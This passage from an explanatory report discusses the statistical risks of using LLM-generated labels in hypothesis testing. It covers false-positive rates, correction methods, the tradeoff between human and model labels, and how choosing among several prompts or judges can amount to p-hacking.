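Baumann and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on their hypotheses. When they used LLM labels without a correction, or just replaced some of them with human labels, they got false positives 30% to 38% of the time instead of the intended 5%. One method, confidence-driven inference, brought the rate down to about 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the share of real differences that the analysis missed, by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected analysis has wide margins of error, however many labels the judge provides, because it estimates the judge's mistakes from a small sample of human labels.

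On average, using 1,000 human labels and no LLM gave the lowest overall risk, but about 20% of the conclusions were still wrong, compared with 31% for the best models on the same balanced measure. With very few human labels, adding a strong LLM's labels could help. The best approach depends on which mistake is worse. Someone announcing a new effect should use human labels or a corrected estimate, while someone screening for problems to investigate later may prefer to accept more false alarms. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that combining several downloadable models before the correction recovers much of the lost precision.

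Thomas and colleagues point out that these corrections do not prevent p-hacking. A valid correction limits false positives to 5% for one analysis, but a researcher can try several judges, prompts and correction methods and report the best result. If a company corrected the estimates from ten prompts, each with a standard error of 1.7 points, and published the lowest, it would understate the harm by up to about 2.6 points on average, or less if all ten used the same 400 human labels. The company can avoid this by choosing its prompt and correction method on other outputs before anyone labels the sample.
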